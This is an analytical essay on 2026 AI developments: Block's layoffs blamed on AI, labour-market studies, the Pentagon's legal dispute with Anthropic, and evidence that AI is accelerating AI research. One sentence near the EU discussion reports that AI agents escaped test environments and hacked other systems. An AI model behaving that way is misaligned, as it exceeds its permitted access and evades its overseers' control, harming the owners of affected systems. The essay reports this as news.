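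Even if that 40% gain is right, it doesn't justify the size of the cut. If each engineer produces 1.4 times as much, a company can maintain its output with 71% (1/1.4) of its engineers, which allows a cut of 29%. To cut 40% of its staff without losing output, it needs everyone who stays to produce about 1.67 times as much (1/0.6). The 24% gain among Microsoft's engineers would allow a cut of only 19%. Block also dismissed people who weren't engineers, and Ahuja gave no figure for them.

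The timing also complicates Dorsey's explanation. He told Wired, in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’*, that the tools had shifted in December. But the two models he named, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, came out in February, so Block had used them for a few weeks at most. Earlier in February, the company had already begun cutting up to 10% of its staff. Dorsey blamed those cuts on performance and said many employees had been "phoning it in".

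### Over-hiring and pressure from investors

Block's workforce grew very quickly, from 3,349 in 2018 to 5,477 in 2020 and 12,985 in 2023, according to the blog post *Block just mass-fired 4,000 people and called it progress*. About 1,200 of those people came with Afterpay, a lender Block bought in 2022. In late 2023 Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", Fortune (2024) reported. Block then capped its headcount. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026), an article in The Block, a news site with no connection to the company. The February layoffs took the workforce back to slightly above its 2020 level.

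Dorsey conceded on X that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, but he said this explanation left out the company's expansion into lending and banking. Ahuja responded by citing gross profit per employee, which had stayed near $500,000 while the workforce grew to about 13,000, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026. The flat early figure suggests that hiring had kept pace with the business. But the expected doubling in 2026 shows very little, because 18% more gross profit and 40% fewer people would raise the figure by a factor of 1.18/0.6, or 1.97, whatever the reason for the layoffs.

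Pressure to raise profits is a more plausible explanation for the layoffs than weak results. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Its new forecast was for adjusted operating income to rise 54% in 2026, three times as fast as gross profit. Block had missed analysts' estimates in the third quarter of 2025, and its shares fell nearly 10% in after-hours trading, according to Fintool, a site for investors. But the next quarter was strong, which makes weak results a poor explanation, at least by February.

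The technology writer and investor Om Malik (2026) thought a comparison with two other payment companies, PayPal and Adyen, showed that Block badly needed to correct its course. But Dorsey told Wired that Block was already ahead of all its peers on cost and revenue per employee.

### Was AI "greatly exaggerated" or irrelevant?

Former staff mostly doubted Dorsey's account. Aaron Zamost, who ran Block's communications from 2015 to 2020, pointed out in the New York Times that the company had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity roles, which he called ordinary cost management. Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a laid-off data analyst, had expected the company to cut jobs because of AI eventually, but not so soon, according to Briefly's *AI skills don't guarantee your job. Just ask these laid-off Block employees*.

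Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, turned down an offer of 75% more pay to stay at Block. Gizmodo inferred that Block might save little if others got similar offers. They can't all have received one, because paying 6,000 people 1.75 times their old salaries would cost as much as paying 10,500 people at the original rates, and Block later projected savings of $800 million to $900 million a year.

Mollick first writes that AI's role in these layoffs was probably "greatly exaggerated" and that the company used it as cover. A paragraph later, he writes that the layoffs "were not about AI". The evidence supports his point about exaggeration, but the later statement goes too far, because Block had used agents for a year and a half and reported gains from them. Over-hiring explains why Block had room to cut, but the company had spent two years trimming its workforce without cutting nearly this deeply.

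The layoffs look most like a bet on what AI would soon be able to do, by a company that already had other reasons to cut. Dorsey came close to saying this when he told Wired that the cuts were "proactive". By December he was stressing a different problem, a chain of command that slowed information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). Companies have removed layers of managers for decades without AI. But his February letter links this to AI by including a plan for a model to "fully orchestrate the company's operations", which is partly what middle managers do.

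### Block after the cuts

Within three weeks Block had rehired at least four people. One said that managers had told him his layoff was a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). The technical lead Richard Hesse said that leaders let him bring back some teammates after he argued that critical work was understaffed, according to Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*. Four rehires after 4,000 layoffs don't suggest that Block regretted the decision.

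Outages don't show obvious damage either. On 26 May a fault stopped some Cash App payments and card transactions for 1 hour 13 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Cash App incident* (2026). But Cash App also had a four-hour incident in January, before the layoffs, and Square (2025) described a failure across both Square and Cash App in February 2025. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and neglected maintenance might take years to cause trouble.

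In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, the company's gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier and its adjusted operating income rose 92%. Spending on product development fell 11%, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, which credits AI and automation with filling the gaps left by departed staff (2026, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*).

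That credit is hard to justify from the accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending, where new consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion. Lending grew faster before the layoffs, by 69% in the last quarter of 2025. Gross profit grew slightly more slowly than in that quarter, so the cuts neither sped up growth nor stopped it. Legal charges and loan losses also rose. The results show that Block could lose 40% of its people and keep growing for at least two quarters, which many critics would not have predicted, but not whether AI did the missing people's work or whether some of that work was unnecessary.

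Block also has a new reason to promote its story, because it now sells other companies Builderlab, a platform based on the tools it built for people and agents to work together.

Dorsey had defended the size of the February layoffs by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November, a day after announcing its results, Block told more employees it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block didn't disclose the number. Its message to staff didn't mention AI by name, but referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks". This smaller round may therefore have had more to do with AI than the February layoffs did.

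### How to recognise a layoff caused by AI

AI causes a layoff if the company would have kept those people without the tools. Nobody can observe that directly, but if AI has taken over the work, the company should still be getting it done, the tools should have been in use before the people left, and the cuts should be concentrated in jobs whose tasks the tools can do. Cuts to a policy team don't meet that last condition unless agents now do the team's work. AI probably wasn't the main reason if rivals that hired just as fast but use little AI made equally deep cuts.

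Companies' own explanations for layoffs are unreliable because an employer may blame AI to impress investors, a practice known as AI-washing, or avoid mentioning AI to prevent bad publicity. Malik cites a January 2026 Oxford Economics report which found that many layoffs blamed on AI were corrections for over-hiring. But Gizmodo notes that employers blamed AI for less than 1% of job losses in 2025, so AI-washing could account for no more than that share.

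Researchers therefore look for patterns across thousands of employers. They usually give each occupation an exposure score, based on how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up. Then they compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession.

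A 13% relative fall in employment in exposed jobs doesn't mean that 13% of those jobs have disappeared. For example, if employment fell 5% in exposed jobs and rose 9% in the others, the relative change would be 0.95/1.09 − 1, or about −13%, and most of the gap would come from growth in the other jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study to find an effect is by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records from 2025 and earlier. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the fall as 16%, probably from a later version of the study.

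The Stanford researchers also allowed for shocks to individual firms by, in effect, comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze can't explain the result. But their method can't easily distinguish the effect of AI from over-hiring in one occupation. If a company hired too many programmers in 2021 and then stopped hiring programmers while still filling other jobs, the data would look much the same as if AI were responsible, because programming is among the most exposed occupations. The age pattern doesn't settle this either, because employers often respond to a slump by hiring fewer people, and new recruits are disproportionately young.

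A second study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, compares firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Junior employment fell relative to senior employment at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors and not because they dismissed many more. If this is the usual pattern, AI's effect is mainly on hiring, and reduced hiring doesn't make the news as layoffs like Block's do. But firms don't adopt AI at random, and the keenest adopters may be technology companies that had over-hired and would have cut junior hiring anyway.

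Some evidence also comes from freelancers, whose clients can stop buying their work without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance machine learning programming rose 24%, while demand for writing and translation fell sharply.

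### Why other studies find little

National data show much less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI about their use of ChatGPT and linked the answers to official registers. This lets researchers study people who use AI, whereas an exposure score only shows who could. The *International AI Safety Report* describes Danish and US studies that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Chandar, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Johnston and Makridis found average gains in employment and total wages in more exposed sectors, but losses where AI mostly replaces people.

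These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers. A 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.26%, which would be easy to miss in national figures. Household surveys also include few people from such a narrow group, so their estimates for it are noisy. Payroll records cover far more workers, but only at firms that use the payroll company. A sector can also grow while hiring fewer beginners.

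The more serious disagreement is about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that exposed jobs were already in decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If so, ChatGPT can't have started the decline, and comparisons that begin at its release may attribute an older problem to AI. Other possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. AI could still have contributed later, but the earlier decline makes the 13% a less certain estimate of its effect.

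AI can also help beginners. In a study of customer support, Brynjolfsson and other colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced staff. An employer could respond by hiring more novices, since they become useful sooner, or by deciding it needs fewer. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, published in November 2026, still treats the net effect on jobs as an open question.

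### How the forecast has fared

Mollick predicted "increasingly real impacts of AI on jobs". There is fair evidence of an effect on young people in exposed occupations, though its size is uncertain. But most of that evidence uses data from before the agents of late 2025, so it mainly concerns chatbots and is little help in judging whether the effect is increasing. Technology companies had laid off more people by August 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026), but a count of layoffs doesn't show what caused them. Todd found no large effect on employment across the whole economy by October.

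Dorsey made a bolder forecast, that most companies would make structural changes like Block's by the end of February 2027. In November, Mollick described companies giving people agents but leaving the organisation much as it was, which suggests that most won't have done so by then.

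## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Mollick's third example is President Trump's order on 27 February, the day after Block announced its layoffs, that every federal agency stop using Claude. Trump gave the order because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude in two ways. Mollick described this as a conflict over who controls the rules for the government's use of Claude, and wrote that the issues were "still not completely clear". Most of the facts have since come out in two court cases, but the judges disagree about how to interpret them.

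### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million from the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

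The military's terms of use were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

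In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

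### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

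Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The government responded with three measures:

1. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. He posted this more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline.
2. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

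The first two measures affected far more than military work. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces Lin's examples from March: the National Endowment for the Arts couldn't use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude couldn't be a defence contractor. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

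### Who should decide?

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say over a supplier's terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Another worry is practical: a commander can't depend on a tool if its maker might object in the middle of an operation.

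Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the deadline that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it. The December remark is more troubling, if Michael's account is accurate, because a commander may not have time to call Anthropic.

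Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. He wanted the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He wanted the limit on surveillance because he thought existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, so staying within it wasn't enough. For example, rules that assume officials only have time to study a few people's records do little to restrain a system that can study everyone's.

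The argument about reliability is easier for a supplier to make, since Anthropic knows better than its customers where Claude fails. The argument about surveillance is political, and the government's point about accountability is strongest there, because filling gaps in the law is Congress's job. But a company's refusal to sell something doesn't stop Congress from acting or the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. The two principles conflict only if no other supplier is adequate, or if the government is allowed to punish a company for refusing.

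The Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who would control future decisions, not over any operation the military was planning.

### Rivals, their employees and other outsiders

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the trust of its biggest government customer, so his assessment isn't neutral.

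Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting the company, and technology trade associations also filed in its support. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the brief for the Pentagon. Those who backed Anthropic in court don't necessarily agree with its limits, since a contractor could think the limits foolish and still fear the same treatment.

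### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Lin heard the challenges to the announcements by Trump and Hegseth and to the designation under section 3252, a procurement law aimed at sabotage by foreign powers and other hostile groups. She suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

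Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found no evidence that Anthropic could make such an attack on a model already in use. Once the government has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see, change or switch off that copy, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future versions.

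The paperwork also counted against the government. Michael wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. The department's rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Nobody recorded what milder measures the department had considered. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

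Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. The timing doesn't show which is right, because Amodei made his final refusal in a public statement. The officials' words are better evidence. Hegseth wrote of a "master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

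Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier. Anthropic also lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, so there was little left to decide on that issue.

### The appeals court ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the designation. In April three of its judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

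They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. Anthropic can affect them before delivery, when it trains them, and the case largely depended on this. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

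On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the 2018 law is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and he wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no hidden switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

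This reasoning has some force, because a company that thinks a use is wrong has a reason to train its model to refuse it, and tests can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Built-in limits can also get in a customer's way even when the company has no bad intent. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

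But every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed in refusing to accept a contract term, so on Katsas's reading a supplier's openness about its limits can be used as evidence against it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the verbs around "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate deception.

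Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe the threats it had in mind. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the CCIA calls the ruling troubling and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty. The CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, so its members have an interest in a narrower law.

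The two courts also differ on whether the government had to hear Anthropic's objections before acting. Lin held that it did, because there was no emergency. Katsas thought any mistake was harmless, since Anthropic later submitted its objections and Hegseth rejected them on 3 June. That seems generous to the Pentagon, because Hegseth had told the public in February that "this decision is final", and officials are harder to persuade once they have publicly committed to a decision.

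Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the definitions. They conflict on the department's motive. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not that advocacy. Lin had put much more weight on what Hegseth and Michael wrote.

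### Where the dispute stands

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

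The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

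Mollick was right in March that the issues were tangled, but some are now clear. Anthropic can't interfere with a copy of Claude that the military is already running, and Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. It is still unclear whether Anthropic asked for a say in live operations, since the main evidence is Michael's account of the December meeting. The courts also haven't settled how far the government may go in penalising a supplier that refuses its demands.

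### Companies and governments since March

Mollick forecast "increasing entanglement between AI companies and policymaking around the world". The clearest support is the government's later dealings with Anthropic. Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but seven weeks later Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials. They discussed Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

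Anthropic also drafted an AI bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

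According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The forecast has held up well, but it was easy to make. The Pentagon already had contracts with AI companies, and the EU had decided two years ahead that its new enforcement powers would start in August 2026. Mollick's harder claim was that conflict between governments and AI companies would grow along with their ties. The Mythos talks are a good example, since the government was seeking Anthropic's cooperation while fighting it in two courts.

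## AI used to build better AI

Mollick expects further disruption partly because AI companies say they are working on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He cites three statements from early 2026. At Davos in January, by Mollick's account, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a company whose models are good at coding and AI research can use them to build the next generation sooner, and that Anthropic's engineers barely wrote code themselves any more. On the same panel, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that all the major labs were working on RSI, but warned that AI still lacked some of the abilities needed and that the risks were real. In February, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

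All three statements come from companies that sell AI, and none describes AI that already improves itself without human help. A finished model can't have helped to make itself, so OpenAI presumably meant that its staff used earlier versions of the model during development. The word "instrumental" doesn't show how much time this saved. Amodei's remark about engineers concerns who writes the code, and Hassabis was describing a goal. The statements are reasonable evidence for Mollick's narrower claim that recursive self-improvement was "an explicit item on the roadmap of every major AI company", though he quotes only three of them.

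### Code, research speed and the loop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would in turn build its own, with no person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

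Most of the argument is about the steps between automated coding and a loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Automating more coding doesn't necessarily make research faster, and research could also speed up once and then stay at the new speed.

Anthropic has published the most about coding. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. It also describes a test in which Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

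That doesn't make research 52 times as fast. A program can time the code and score the result immediately, but a researcher also has to choose ideas worth testing, wait for scarce chips to run experiments, and interpret the results.

### The loop in stages

The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. Better models can do more research work, so the company in effect has more researchers.
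2. More research labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power (compute) for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models, and the cycle starts again.

Each stage can be weaker than it looks. New models may improve mainly at work that was never slowing research. METR found models much stronger on tasks that a program can check than on tasks that need judgment, and research involves both. At the second stage, a company with ten times as many ideas but no additional chips will leave most of them untested.

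At the third stage, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Davidson adds that some methods may emerge only at a larger scale, so nobody could benefit from them until the company trains a bigger model. Mollick also mentions data as a possible limit. Models need fresh material to learn from, and tasks with reliable answers are hard to produce in some fields.

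Suppose a new model is 10% better than the last and gives the company 30% more research labour. The company has no extra chips, so its total research effort rises by only 15%, which makes the next model 12% better. That 12% gain leads to 36% more labour, 18% more effort and a 14.4% gain in the model after that. The next two gains are about 17% and 21%. Each gain is 1.2 times the last, so progress keeps accelerating.

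Now suppose ideas are harder to find, and 15% more effort makes the next model only 6% better. Each round's gain is then 0.6 times the last, so the gains are 10%, 6%, 3.6%, 2.2% and so on. Even after many rounds, the models would be only about 27% better than at the start.

AI helps to build better AI in both cases, but the loop accelerates by itself only if the product of the three stages' strengths is above 1. That product is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 in one case and 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in the other. When it is below 1, the loop's boost to progress fades, and the company depends again on buying chips and hiring people.

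### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

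METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After weighing this with other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR staff said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Some coverage left out the limit to well-specified tasks, including AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider usefulness uncertain.

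The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real progress.

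The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the pace. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's documents, to 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

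A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR guesses that AI is now responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be making progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. People are still essential. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

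A factor of 1.6 would fit the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which Benzinga (2026) summarised as saying that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), had a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

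METR separately reviewed the same report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the second and third stages of the loop. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle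 the matter.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic gives some reason to trust its summaries of secret evidence, because it criticised the company's argument even while accepting the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Because of other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

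### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version.

Cotra compares METR's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities. One threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. That is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgment, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two.

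She then argues that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through bigger training runs and through better methods. Suppose bigger runs account for a share *c* of the old rate of progress and haven't accelerated. To double the total, better methods have to arrive (2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as fast. This is 2.5 times if *c* is a third and 3 times if *c* is a half.
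2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't accelerated, research output grows with the square root of labour. Making output 2.5 times as fast then takes 2.5², or about 6 times, as much labour, and making it 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed goes on rising. Cotra therefore guesses that it is now about ten times what Anthropic would have without AI.

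She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside, with everything they do sped up, including reading and talking. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't help nearly as much, because they would have to coordinate.

The second step affects the result most. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, making methods arrive 2.5 times as fast would take about 3.7 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it would take about 21 times as much. METR may have seen evidence on the right weights that readers haven't. Cotra also uses a rate of two that she attributes mostly to AI. Using the smaller factor of 1.6 would lower all her figures.

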